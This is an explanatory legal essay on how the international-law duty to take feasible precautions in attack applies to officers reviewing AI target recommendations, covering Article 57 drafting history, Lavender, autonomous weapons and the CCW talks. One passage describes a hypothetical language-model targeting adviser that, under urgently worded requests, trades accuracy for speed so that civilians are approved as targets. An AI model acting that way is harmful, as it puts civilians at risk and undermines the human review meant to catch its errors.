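# Feasible precautions as a standard for human oversight of AI recommendations

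## The rule on feasible precautions and why it is applied to AI

Feasible precautions are the steps that an attacker in war must take, as far as practically possible, to avoid harming civilians. The duty is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and is also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war. The duty's main written source is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that they may lawfully strike the target.

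Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to propose targets, and lawyers have had to work out what the duty to take feasible precautions requires of the person who approves them. If a program recommends a strike on a certain house, an officer has to approve or reject it. A commander, a legal adviser or, later, a court must be able to say how much checking the officer had to do before approving the strike.

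In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) examines the problem through a reported case from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to find operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad by rating most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100. Anyone rated above a set threshold became a proposed target. According to the magazine, a human operator then checked only that the person was male, since the groups had no known female operatives. The report's accuracy remains disputed. Israel has responded to such reports by arguing that staff in its wider targeting process verify targets as they would without AI. Wolf therefore treats the account only as an illustration. In that account, a person approved every target, but it remains an open question whether that person did enough to verify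 them.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction is the basic rule of IHL on the conduct of hostilities. The parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. Lawyers also use "military objective" loosely for people whom an attacker may lawfully target.

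Civilians may still die in a lawful attack because they live or work near the target. Under the rule of proportionality, attackers must not launch an attack if they can expect it to cause incidental civilian losses that are excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that verification has to come first, because this comparison only makes sense for a lawful target. If a supposed command post is really a clinic, even a careful estimate of the harm to its neighbours is of no use.

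Precautions are the practical steps that make it possible to follow the other two rules: gathering information, choosing the weapon and the time of attack, and stopping when something looks wrong. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that the rules on precautions are obligatory standards of conduct, and that a state which violates them incurs international responsibility. Some readers have instead taken the more general wording in Article 57 as mere encouragement.

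### What Article 57 requires

The article contains several duties, which apply at different moments and to different people:

- **Constant care.** In all military operations, forces must take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects. "Operations" is wider than "attacks" and takes in troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting.
- **Verification.** Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military, that they are neither civilian nor under special protection, and that the Protocol does not otherwise prohibit attacking them.
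- **Choice of means and methods.** The same people must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid incidental harm or at least keep it to a minimum. They must also refrain from attacks that would be disproportionate.
- **Cancellation.** Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.
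- **Warning and choice of target.** Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

Quéguiner gives concrete examples of such precautions. In the 1991 Gulf war, planners advised pilots to attack bridges in cities lengthwise, so that a bomb released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on the housing along the banks. In April 1999 NATO described how a pilot who had already fired a weapon at a radar site in Yugoslavia noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods.

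The duty to verify extends only to what is feasible, but the duty to cancel has no such limit. This difference matters for anyone reviewing a machine's output. An officer can explain that a further check was not feasible, but an officer who has already seen that the building is a school cannot continue on the grounds that checking was difficult.

### How the drafters arrived at "everything feasible"

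The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of IHL, prepared the draft that governments worked from, which offered two versions of the verification rule. In one, those who plan or decide upon an attack "shall ensure" that the objectives are duly identified as military. In the other, they "shall take all reasonable steps to ensure" it.

A committee of the diplomatic conference in Geneva discussed the choice between "shall ensure" and "reasonable steps" on 17 February 1975. The British delegate, Sir David Hughes-Morgan, objected that "shall ensure" implied an absolute obligation, which was unrealistic. Australia's delegate raised a similar objection, and Canada's said that absolute certainty was impossible and wanted to add the idea of reasonableness. The United States also preferred "reasonable steps". Finland's delegate leaned toward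 "shall ensure", saying it gave civilians better protection, but conceded that it might create practical difficulties.

The Belgian delegate, Genot, observed that the Highway Code was much more detailed than the rules the conference was drafting, and suggested borrowing civil law's distinction between obligations of result and obligations of means. An obligation of result requires a person to bring about a specific outcome and excuses them from liability only on narrow grounds such as force majeure, while an obligation of means requires them to do everything possible towards the outcome. On this view, precautions in attack were an obligation of means.

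The wording of the final text differed from both drafts: "verify" replaced "ensure", and "everything feasible" replaced "all reasonable steps". An attacker must therefore do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, but does not have to guarantee it. International lawyers usually call this a duty of conduct, as opposed to a duty of result. A strike that kills civilians because the attacker misidentified the target does not automatically breach the duty. A commander who bombs on a hunch does breach it, even if the building turns out to be full of soldiers.

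States argued over the cancellation rule as well. The draft required those who launch an attack to cancel it "if possible" once they saw that the target was not military. Finland, Sweden and Brazil wanted to delete those two words. This surprised the American delegate, because he regarded an obligation to act "if possible" as the highest degree of obligation. The words do not appear in the treaty.

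Government experts had complained before the conference that the precautions were vague. The ICRC's representative replied that the wording was deliberately flexible, and that it was up to the parties to make it more precise based on how they organised their forces and which troops they engaged. So the treaty sets no minimum number of sources or minimum review time. Armed forces have to set these figures themselves, including for AI recommendations.

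### What "feasible" means

Governments soon began to argue about what "feasible" meant. When Britain signed the Protocol, it interpreted the word broadly, as whatever an attacker could do in practice given the whole situation at the time, including anything that affected whether the operation would succeed. Critics thought that including the operation's success allowed attackers to put military interests ahead of humanitarian ones. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it amended its declaration to include humanitarian interests too. Quéguiner records that Belgium, Spain and Italy adopted the same interpretation when they ratified.

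Lawyers now generally define a precaution as feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, counting both humanitarian and military considerations. States wrote this definition into two protocols to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the protocol on incendiary weapons and the 1996 amended protocol on mines (Article 3(10)). Strictly, the definitions apply only to the weapons those protocols cover, and Article 57 itself does not define the term. But a definition that states have agreed to in treaties carries more weight than one government's declaration about its own obligations, and no other definition has comparable support.

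Under the definition, what is feasible depends on the circumstances at the time and on the means the force has, and both bear directly on AI. A reviewer with an hour and a drone overhead must take more precautions than one with neither. Quéguiner reads the verification duty as not requiring states to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but requiring them to systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them. A rich army with many sensors and analysts therefore has to do more before it strikes than a poor one. Some writers find this unfair, since IHL is supposed to bind both sides equally. Quéguiner answers that letting a well-equipped force take less care because its enemy has worse equipment would defeat the law's protective purpose.

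Despite this definition, which precautions count as feasible remains controversial in many cases, as the ICRC acknowledges in its online casebook. It adds that the importance and urgency of destroying the target may influence the answer. Wolf points out that it is unusual for the law to consider military burdens at all. A state may not argue that the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects has become too burdensome to obey. Under the verification rule, however, it may consider the delay, staff time and risk to its own troops that a check would involve, but it must weigh these against the lives the check could save.

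For attacks at sea or in the air, the Protocol instead requires "all reasonable precautions". The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, treats this as a different standard and notes that the US Commander's Handbook uses the same words. The "feasible" standard still applies to air strikes on land targets, which make up most of the strikes for which AI systems have recommended targets.

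### Who owes the duty

States that have joined the Protocol owe the duty under the treaty. The United States signed it but has never ratified it, and Israel is not a party. Both states are bound by customary law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Sari describes target verification as a recognised rule of customary law. Wolf calls it "likely" to be customary, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The ICRC finds that the rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist in custom, alongside the Protocol, for both kinds of conflict.

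Quéguiner goes further, arguing that the Protocol merely wrote down existing law on this point, although the ICRC's own commentary called the identification requirement new. The disagreement now has little effect on whether the duty exists, but it has more effect on the details, because a state outside the treaty can accept the customary rule and still contest a particular reading of the treaty's words.

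Declassified papers on the negotiations, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that American officials were thinking about those words early. Pentagon officials feared that others would read the agreement as prohibiting the use of nuclear weapons. The Joint Staff considered protecting civilians in a general nuclear war not "feasible", which shows that a word meant to make commanders do more can also be used to justify doing nothing.

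Within a state's forces, the verification duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Lawyers disagree about how far down the chain of command that phrase applies, and about whether software may carry out part of the verification.

### Software that recommends and weapons that act

This debate involves two kinds of military AI. An AI decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or courses of action and leaves the decision to a person. Lavender was reportedly one such system. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Such weapons predate modern AI. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, searches for incoming threats, tracks them and fires without operator input during the engagement.

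Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, explain that if an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, force may follow at once, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only when a human acts on it. The human is a fragile safeguard. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate scrutiny, and of the human becoming a "passive approver". They also observe that the line between the two kinds of system can blur in use. When an officer approves each recommendation within seconds, a decision-support system operates much like an autonomous weapon.

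Decision-support systems also come into use earlier than autonomous weapons, which operate during the mission itself. Their recommendations can shape the target list long before anyone has assigned an aircraft. A force therefore has more chances to check the output, but there are also more steps where an error can enter unnoticed.

### Why other phrases left a gap

For years, the diplomatic debate about human oversight concerned autonomous weapons, and participants used terms other than "feasible precautions". Campaigners and many governments called for "meaningful human control". In Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, the US Department of Defense asks for systems that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

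Both phrases express a sensible concern, but what each requires depends on an adjective. Two people can agree that control must be meaningful and still disagree about whether looking at a photograph for thirty seconds is enough. No treaty on the conduct of war defines either term. Related vocabulary is also unsettled. Sari finds no authoritative account of what "selecting" a target involves, although most definitions of autonomous weapons rely on that verb. In June 2026, the chair of the UN expert group on such weapons was still circulating draft wording.

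The phrases fit recommendation software particularly badly. A human makes the final decision in a decision-support system by definition, so a demand for human control can seem satisfied before anyone has asked what the human does. The requirement to do "everything feasible to verify" focuses on what the human does. For a particular strike, one can list the checks available to the staff and ask which they made and why they left out the rest. People will often dispute the answers, but they at least share a binding text, an agreed definition and a record of what the drafters rejected.

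The duty may also apply to people other than the officer who approves a recommendation. Wolf notes that legal writing on decision-support systems has focused on this officer's time, knowledge and biases. A planner who sets the score above which a name becomes a target also affects the chance that a civilian ends up on the list, and does so for every name the system produces.

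## Who must verify a target, at what stage, and whether it must be a person

Many people contribute to a strike on a target recommended by software. Engineers train the system, planners set the score above which a name becomes a target, an officer approves the name, a commander orders the attack and a pilot releases the bomb. Article 57 places the verification duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Before asking how much checking is enough, one has to know which of these people the phrase covers and what they must establish.

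### Which people plan or decide upon an attack

Delegates at the Geneva conference disagreed about the phrase. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes the Swiss delegation, which feared that the ambiguous wording would burden junior personnel with their superiors' responsibility. Switzerland said it would read the obligations as applying only to high commands. Austria also thought that only a higher level of command could take the precautions. Switzerland entered a reservation to this part of the article when it ratified the Protocol in 1982 and withdrew the reservation in 2005.

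In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC conceded that the concern had some basis. But it reported that a very large majority of delegations wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat, where low-ranking officers may have to make grave decisions about civilians. To address the concern, the ICRC thought the high command should train its personnel well enough to act correctly.

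Most states now reject any fixed cut-off by rank, according to Sari. Under the British manual on the law of armed conflict, responsibility can lie with anyone from a commander-in-chief to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative". Responsibility depends on whether the person has any discretion over how the attack proceeds.

Jensen retells an example from Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, that shows how the test works in practice. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer reviews an enemy position and approves it as a target. An F-16 pilot is briefed, and ground crew load the details into the aircraft's systems. Bad weather then hides the target. The pilot has to rely on the aircraft's computer, the weapon's guidance and the targeting cell's work, and at no point gathers intelligence or analyses the law. Such a pilot has little discretion and so little to verify.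 Under the *Tallinn Manual*, a person who launches a cyber attack without knowing what the target is likewise has to do only what is feasible in their position. Anyone who learns that the target is protected must still act on that knowledge.

By this test, even a junior officer owes the duty if they can reject a name that software has proposed. So does the planner who sets the threshold score. The commander who decides whether the headquarters will use the system has more discretion than either.

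Engineers are a harder case. Jensen wants to extend responsibility beyond commanders to people in research, production and weapons review, and concludes that this leaves no gap in accountability. The treaty's wording does not easily cover all of these people. A contractor who built a classifier years before the war did not plan or decide upon an attack in any ordinary sense, although an engineer who adjusts its threshold for a headquarters during a campaign may well have done so. For the contractor's part of the work, it makes more sense to hold the commander responsible for finding out how well the system performs before relying on it.

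### What a verifier has to establish

Sari derives four steps of verification from Article 57's wording and drafting history and from military manuals, though the article itself does not list them. They apply, for example, when a drone operator sees a long vehicle under some trees.

The attacker first has to gather information about the vehicle and the wider situation, because an object's status can depend on how the enemy is using it. A 1973 ICRC commentary on the draft rules named land and air reconnaissance as the way to do this, and treated a complete lack of information as a bar to attack. The attacker then has to assess how reliable the information is, since an image may be blurred or a report from the ground may be two days old. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* lists this assessment first among feasible precautions.

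The next step is legal characterisation, the only one that Article 57 states expressly. The attacker must decide whether a vehicle of this kind, used in this way, is a military objective, and whether any other rule in the Protocol prohibits attacking it. Finally, in a step Sari calls individuation, the attacker must confirm that the vehicle the missile is about to hit is the one that all these findings are about.

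The duty to verify concerns a specific person or object. A drone operator who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives still has to decide whether the vehicle under the trees is a launcher or a lorry. International courts have taken the same view. In *Strugar*, which concerned the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges found no credible intelligence about the specific target, so a bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was no defence. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeals judges did not accept that the general character of a zone determined whether attacks within it were lawful.

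A score from a system such as Lavender combines the first two steps in a single number. A reviewer who sees "85" cannot tell whether the software had a lot of unreliable data about the person or a few solid facts. The score also does not show that the person the missile will hit is the person who was scored.

### Where errors enter before and after approval

Sari's four steps describe what someone has to establish to verify a target. Wolf follows a decision-support system through its use and asks at which points someone makes a choice that could put a civilian on the target list.

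A force first decides which people or objects it may lawfully attack, a stage called legal qualification. The decision can cover one person or object ("this bridge") or a whole class ("active members of armed group X"). Wolf finds few signs that states intend to use AI for this stage. The force then chooses a method for sorting individuals into targets and non-targets. It might use soldiers on the ground, analysts with files, or software whose proposals a human confirms. After that, it chooses which features the method will use to sort them.

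Some facts about a person, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, make them a lawful target. Software usually has to rely on proxies, which only correlate with such facts. A uniform is a proxy, though a very good one in a conventional war between states. Fighters who hide among civilians do not wear uniforms, so a system may combine many weak proxies. The proxies mentioned in media reports about Israel's systems include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address.

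Wolf illustrates the effect with invented figures. Someone who shows ten such features might have a 90% chance of belonging to the armed group. With nine, the chance may fall to 80%, or to 75% if a different feature is missing, and with eight to 70%. A further feature that counts against membership, such as being female in a group with no known women, could reduce it to 0.1%. Somebody must decide which score is high enough, and a lower threshold flags more civilians as well as more fighters.

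The system classifies actual people only after this, and a human then confirms or rejects its proposals. If the force does not know where an approved person is, it must still identify and locate them. Most older targeting required only one of two decisions. Soldiers who meet an enemy face to face usually need to decide either whether he belongs to the enemy force or whether he is the man they are looking for. A system that picks names from a database requires both decisions, often hours or days apart and with different data.

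An error can enter at each stage, as in the hypothetical case of a civilian who repairs mobile phones in a city where an armed group operates.

| Stage | How the repairman ends up under attack | What the officer who approves the name could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Planners treat everyone the group pays as a fighter, and it pays him to mend phones at a school | Nothing, if the officer checks only whether he is on the payroll |
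| Choice of method | The commander replaces slow work by analysts with faster software that makes more mistakes | Nothing, because the file does not show what the analysts would have found |
| Choice of features | Engineers count frequent changes of phone as a sign of membership, and he tests dozens a week | His trade, if the file mentions it |
| Classification | The software merges his records with those of a fighter who has the same name | The mismatch, if the officer opens the underlying records |
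| Identification | The software recognises a real fighter by his phone, which he has left at the shop | Nothing, because the error comes after approval |
| Location | The software reports that a real fighter has come home, but he has moved out and the repairman has moved in | Nothing, because the error comes after approval |

In the first two rows, the officer could do the assigned job perfectly and still miss the error, because it lies in the instructions or in a decision the officer never sees. In the last two, the officer approves the right name and the repairman still dies. The officer could catch only the errors in the third and fourth rows, and only with the file and enough time to read it. +972 Magazine reported that the check for Lavender was whether the person was male, which would have caught none of the six errors.

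Wolf doubts that a human could retrace how software reached its result in the time military operations allow. More realistically, the officer could look at the proposal and some of the data to judge whether the proposal seems right, or check it against a feature the software has not used.

Improving an earlier stage can save as many civilians as adding a good reviewer. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 people and two in ten are civilians, which Wolf uses as an example of a high rate. An officer who catches half of these 200 false positives leaves 100 civilians on the list. Better features that halved the system's errors beforehand would also leave 100, and an officer who then caught half of those would leave 50.

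Legal writers have mostly discussed whether an object qualifies as a military objective, but Wolf argues from the purpose of Article 57 that its duty of care must cover every stage, including these earlier ones. He imagines a force that carefully establishes that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to attack from so high up that they cannot distinguish it from similar civilian factories nearby. The legal work would be worthless, he reasons, if the law allowed careless identification. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor described both tasks, saying that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly.

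The argument is convincing for identification and location, which are part of carrying out a particular attack. It is less straightforward for the choice of features, which may happen months before anyone has an attack in mind. But a commander who later relies on those features to choose whom to attack is planning attacks by then. If the commander could feasibly have learned how often the features point to civilians but never asked, the commander has not done everything feasible to verify the target.

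### Why a place on an approved list is not enough

A correctly approved target can also stop being a military objective before it is attacked. A hotel housing an enemy headquarters is a military objective while the staff are working there, but may no longer be one the day after they leave. The British manual uses the example of a headquarters that moves to explain why commanders must keep reviewing their target lists. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a person or object on an approved list does not discharge the duty to verify. The Norwegian manual also requires forces that lose sight of a person they intend to attack to identify the person again.

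The ICRC explained in 1973 that it had given those who launch an attack separate obligations because observations made during planning might prove partly wrong, or the situation might have changed profoundly since. Sari concludes that verification continues from the start of planning until the attack begins.

Headquarters staff work from a file when they validate a target, which means formally confirming that it is lawful, and days or weeks may pass before anyone fires. NATO doctrine therefore requires "positive identification" just before the attack, when the forces carrying it out use sight, electronic sensors or other means to match the actual person or object to the file. When a target appears unexpectedly, the same steps follow in quick succession, and forces track the target continuously to avoid confusing it with something else.

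Positive identification can fall short of what the law requires. Ekelhof, whom Sari cites, notes that a single intelligence source may sometimes satisfy the procedure without showing that the object is a lawful target. For example, a pilot might confirm that a building is the hotel on the list without learning anything about who is inside.

For AI recommendations, this means every score needs a date. A man whose phone records made him look like a fighter in March may be too badly wounded to fight by May. If the system does not update the score, someone has to check for such changes before the strike, and if it does, someone has to make sure the new data reaches the person who can stop the attack.

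### Whether the verifier must be a person

For decades, armed forces have used radar and computers to find targets, and Blanchard and Bruun report wide agreement that IHL allows people to rely on automated tools to inform and carry out their legal judgments. There is disagreement about whether a human must always do some part of verification. The debate has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, where no human looks at the individual target, but the answer also affects how far an officer may defer to a recommendation.

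Jensen argues that Article 57 contains no such requirement, because it prescribes an analysis without specifying who or what must perform it. He proposes that the law should demand the "best application possible" of its rules, not just the best that humans can manage. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said similarly in 2019 that human control could be a useful means of following the law but should not be an end in itself. Jensen adds that states disagree widely. Greece and Germany have said that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets, while Britain has said that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable.

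The disagreement among states shows that they have not agreed on a new prohibition, but it does not settle what the existing words mean, and "those who plan or decide" most naturally refers to people. Ekelhof's example of the pilot also supports Jensen less than he suggests. The pilot can attack without seeing the target because other people have already examined that particular target, whereas nobody has examined a target that an autonomous weapon finds on its own. The example shows that a team can share the work of verification, but not that verification can happen without any person doing it.

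Jensen's position also depends on machines being able to apply the rules, which he leaves to future technology and to the legal reviews that states conduct before fielding a weapon. He quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on why this may be difficult. Machines learn from precisely labelled examples, but the law's terms are vague, perhaps deliberately, so that people can consider the context and argue about the decision afterwards. The problem is worst for proportionality and less serious for questions such as whether a radar signal comes from an enemy air-defence unit.

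The ICRC takes the opposite view in its 2026 paper *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues*, which Sari examines. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective, and cannot delegate this to "machine processes". Whether someone is a civilian, for example, depends on context and values that a generalised target profile cannot capture.

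The ICRC concludes that, because nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active, the user must make all the legal assessments before activating it. These must cover every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area of operation and for as long as it operates. The ICRC calls for limits on the types of target, the area and the duration, because no one could make these assessments without them.

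Sari makes two objections. The first is that technical and legal tasks are hard to separate. Software that compares a sensor image with a stored profile, and requires a certain level of confidence before it reports a match, both gathers information and assesses its reliability, and Article 57 requires both. The second, more fundamental objection is that if verification concerns a specific object, an operator cannot complete it before the weapon has found one. Anyone who insists that humans must make every legal determination would then have to conclude that all autonomous weapons are unlawful. Some scholars do, but the ICRC and most states do not.

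The ICRC could reply that in some settings an operator knows enough in advance. If a weapon attacks only one type of military radar and searches for twenty minutes in a stretch of sea without civilian traffic, the operator has in effect judged everything it could hit. This is a good answer for such narrow cases, but it becomes weaker the longer the weapon searches and the more varied the objects it may encounter.

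Sari proposes dividing the tasks between humans and the weapon, and he compares two configurations based on real Israeli weapons. The Harpy flies to an assigned area and searches for radar emissions that match a library of hostile air-defence systems. It dives onto a radar that matches, but aborts if the radar stops emitting. Humans decide beforehand that such radars are military objectives and how closely an emission must match. The weapon gathers some of the information, assesses it and picks out the individual radar. Its task is fairly simple because the emission it detects also defines the class of target.

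The other configuration draws on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with target-recognition software. Normally, the pilot assigns each weapon a particular target. Sari imagines such a system searching by itself for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, ranking what it finds and tracking the selected target until impact. Humans still define the classes of target, but the system relies on learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so it can make the same kind of mistake as software that treats changing phones often as a sign of membership. If it also adjusted its own profiles during use, it would be hard to say whether it was applying a human's legal decision or making a new one.

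Sari says that if people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. If involving them would slow an attack so much that it lost its military value, he would allow a capable system to perform all four parts of verification. That goes further than his two examples, in which humans perform the legal characterisation. He also notes that the French text of Article 57 uses "ceux qui" for those who plan or decide, which he reads as not limited to natural persons, but a pronoun is weak evidence that negotiators in the 1970s meant to leave room for machines.

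Even if a machine is allowed to verify the target, the attack must still be proportionate, and nobody can judge proportionality until the weapon has found its target. Sari sees three options. The weapon can send its data back to a human, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, which current systems cannot do well. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it less useful in many places.

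Sari's comparison gives the most useful rule for recommendation software. If a human check is feasible and would make the result more reliable, the force must include it, whether or not the law reserves any task to humans in principle. The ICRC's position adds a design requirement, set out in a 2019 paper, that decision-support systems used in attacks must enable combatants to make the legal judgments themselves. A screen that shows only a name, a score and an "approve" button does not meet that requirement. Both approaches therefore count against relying on the passive approver Blanchard and Bruun warn about.

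### What governments have agreed

US policy also classifies weapons by who selects the target. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", whom the directive defines as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A guided bomb aimed at a house that software recommended would normally count as semi-autonomous, because an officer approved the house as a target. The definitions do not specify how much thought the officer must give to a recommendation before the choice counts as the officer's own.

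The UN talks face the same difficulty. The expert group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty whose protocols define "feasible". The group chair's draft of 5 June 2026, known as the rolling text, covers lethal systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by a human operator. It excludes a weapon if the people behind the attack have themselves picked out the particular target or group of targets it will strike.

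Earlier drafts used "or" or "and/or" between some of these verbs. Supporters of "and" wanted to avoid regulating weapons that forces already use lawfully. Critics objected that, with "and", a system could fall outside the definition because a human merely rubber-stamps its proposals. Sari agrees this is a concern, but would address it by returning to "select and engage" and defining selection broadly. The question would then be which parts of the selection humans actually perform.

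The draft calls for human judgment and control appropriate to the context and to what the weapon can do, and adds that this does not mean constant direct control. Several delegations complained that the idea was too vague. Another provision calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". According to Sari, this could mean either that a human must answer for the assessment or that a human must make it. The chair's commentary does not clarify which, so the draft leaves the dispute between Jensen and the ICRC unresolved.

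Supporters of a treaty had hoped that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 would start formal negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described a plan by Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru for fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

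However, the CCW decides by consensus, and its 128 member states did not all agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). On 21 November, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding.

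Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might have done little to regulate software that only recommends targets. Blanchard and Bruun surveyed the field in June 2025 and found no multilateral forum dedicated to regulating decision-support systems. Article 57 and its customary equivalent therefore remain the main law for an officer who has to approve or reject a recommended target.

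## Choosing which checks are feasible

Article 57 does not list the checks that an officer must make before approving a recommended target. The officer can recheck the individual target, and the headquarters can change how the system produces its recommendations. The law requires only the feasible checks, so someone has to know the options and how burdensome each would be.

### The checks available

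The table combines precautions that Wolf proposes for decision-support systems with checks from ordinary intelligence work.

| Check | How it can help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Newer imagery | Shows that the enemy has left or that civilians have moved in | Drone, aircraft or satellite time |
| Second independent source | Exposes a mistake or deception in the first source | Analysts' time and delay |
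| Open-source search | Finds a public map, website or post that identifies a clinic or school | A few minutes of an analyst's time |
| No-strike list | Shows that someone has already recorded the place as protected | Very little, if the list is current |
| Feature the machine did not use | Reveals an innocent explanation for the pattern the software found | Time, and some real targets rejected |
| Plausibility check | Turns up records that do not fit the recommendation | A trained reviewer's time |
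| Stricter score threshold | Keeps weakly supported names off the list | Real targets missed |
| Measuring the error rate | Shows how often the system is wrong | Thorough examination of a sample of files |
| Slower method | Avoids mistakes that software makes and analysts do not | Fewer targets a day, or more staff |

Most of these checks help with the first two of Sari's four steps, gathering information and judging its reliability. A no-strike list helps with legal characterisation. Only a fresh look shortly before the attack can confirm that the weapon is about to hit the person or vehicle in the file.

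Newer imagery matters because much of the information about planned targets is old. Lubin (2022), in *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency*, explains that forces collect and archive much of it long before an operation, often in peacetime. He cites an Israeli air force officer who thought it essential to recheck stored targets every few months, because the enemy might empty a weapons store and build a kindergarten there. That interval may be acceptable for a bunker, but not for a house that is a target only because of who is inside.

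A second source helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. If software has wrongly flagged a man because of his phone records, another report based on the same records will repeat the error. More of the same surveillance may not help either. In January 2015, an American drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. According to Lubin, hundreds of hours of surveillance had not revealed that they were there.

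Sometimes an analyst can easily find a fact that the software has not used. In the hypothetical case of the phone repairman, that fact is his trade, which explains why he handles so many phones. A plausibility check, in which the reviewer asks whether the recommendation seems right, is harder to define. Wolf expects its results to depend on the reviewer's time, training and working hours, and on how easy the system is to understand.

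Such a check might also catch bias from the training data. Wolf imagines software trained on a conflict in which most fighters belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The software may learn to treat membership in the first group as a sign of being a fighter. If a force then uses the software where civilians also belong to that group, it may flag many of them by mistake. A reviewer who knows the area might notice these errors.

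### Checks on the system itself

The last three checks in the table apply to every recommendation at once. Wolf uses an invented example to show the effect of a stricter threshold. Suppose 99% of people who show every feature the software looks for are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every feature. If the force accepts only complete matches, about one nomination in 100 will be wrong, and the system will miss half of the fighters. If the force also accepts people who show 90% of the features, the system will find more fighters but also flag more civilians.

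A slower method is a precaution only if it makes fewer mistakes. Wolf stresses that software is not necessarily less accurate than analysts. A force that has never compared the two cannot know whether going back to analysts would protect anyone.

He therefore puts measuring the error rate first. Without knowing that rate, the force cannot estimate how many civilians any other check would save. If the rate is extremely high and reviewers do not correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which no military benefit can justify.

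Some errors appear only once a system is in use. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) describes a hypothetical targeting adviser based on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. It performs well in testing. Then officers under pressure start phrasing their requests urgently, and the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy. A month later, an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilian.

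Kwik regards the first such failures as genuine accidents, because nobody had reason to expect them, but thinks a force can prevent many repetitions by reporting and analysing errors and adapting how it uses the system. He presents this framework as best practice and does not claim that the law already requires all of it, though it has some legal support. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found that a bombardment by "utterly inexperienced" Eritrean pilots and ground crew showed a lack of essential care, made worse by Eritrea's failure to prevent a recurrence. Once a force knows that urgent wording misleads its software, it would be hard to call asking the same question again in neutral words unfeasible, because doing so takes seconds.

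### Acceptable reasons for leaving out a check

Military manuals give commanders several factors to consider. In *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* (2017), a study group of the International Law Association, a worldwide body of international lawyers, compares the British and American lists. For verification, the British manual has five factors:

- whether the commander can personally verify the target
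- orders from higher authority about what forces must not attack
- intelligence reports, reconnaissance pictures and any other information the commander already holds
- the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when to use force
- the risks that verification would create for the commander's own troops

Information the headquarters already has can count for or against a further check. If an analyst confirmed an hour ago that a launcher was in a field, another search may add little. But if the headquarters has a report that the target building is a clinic, the reviewer cannot ignore that report just because the software did not display it.

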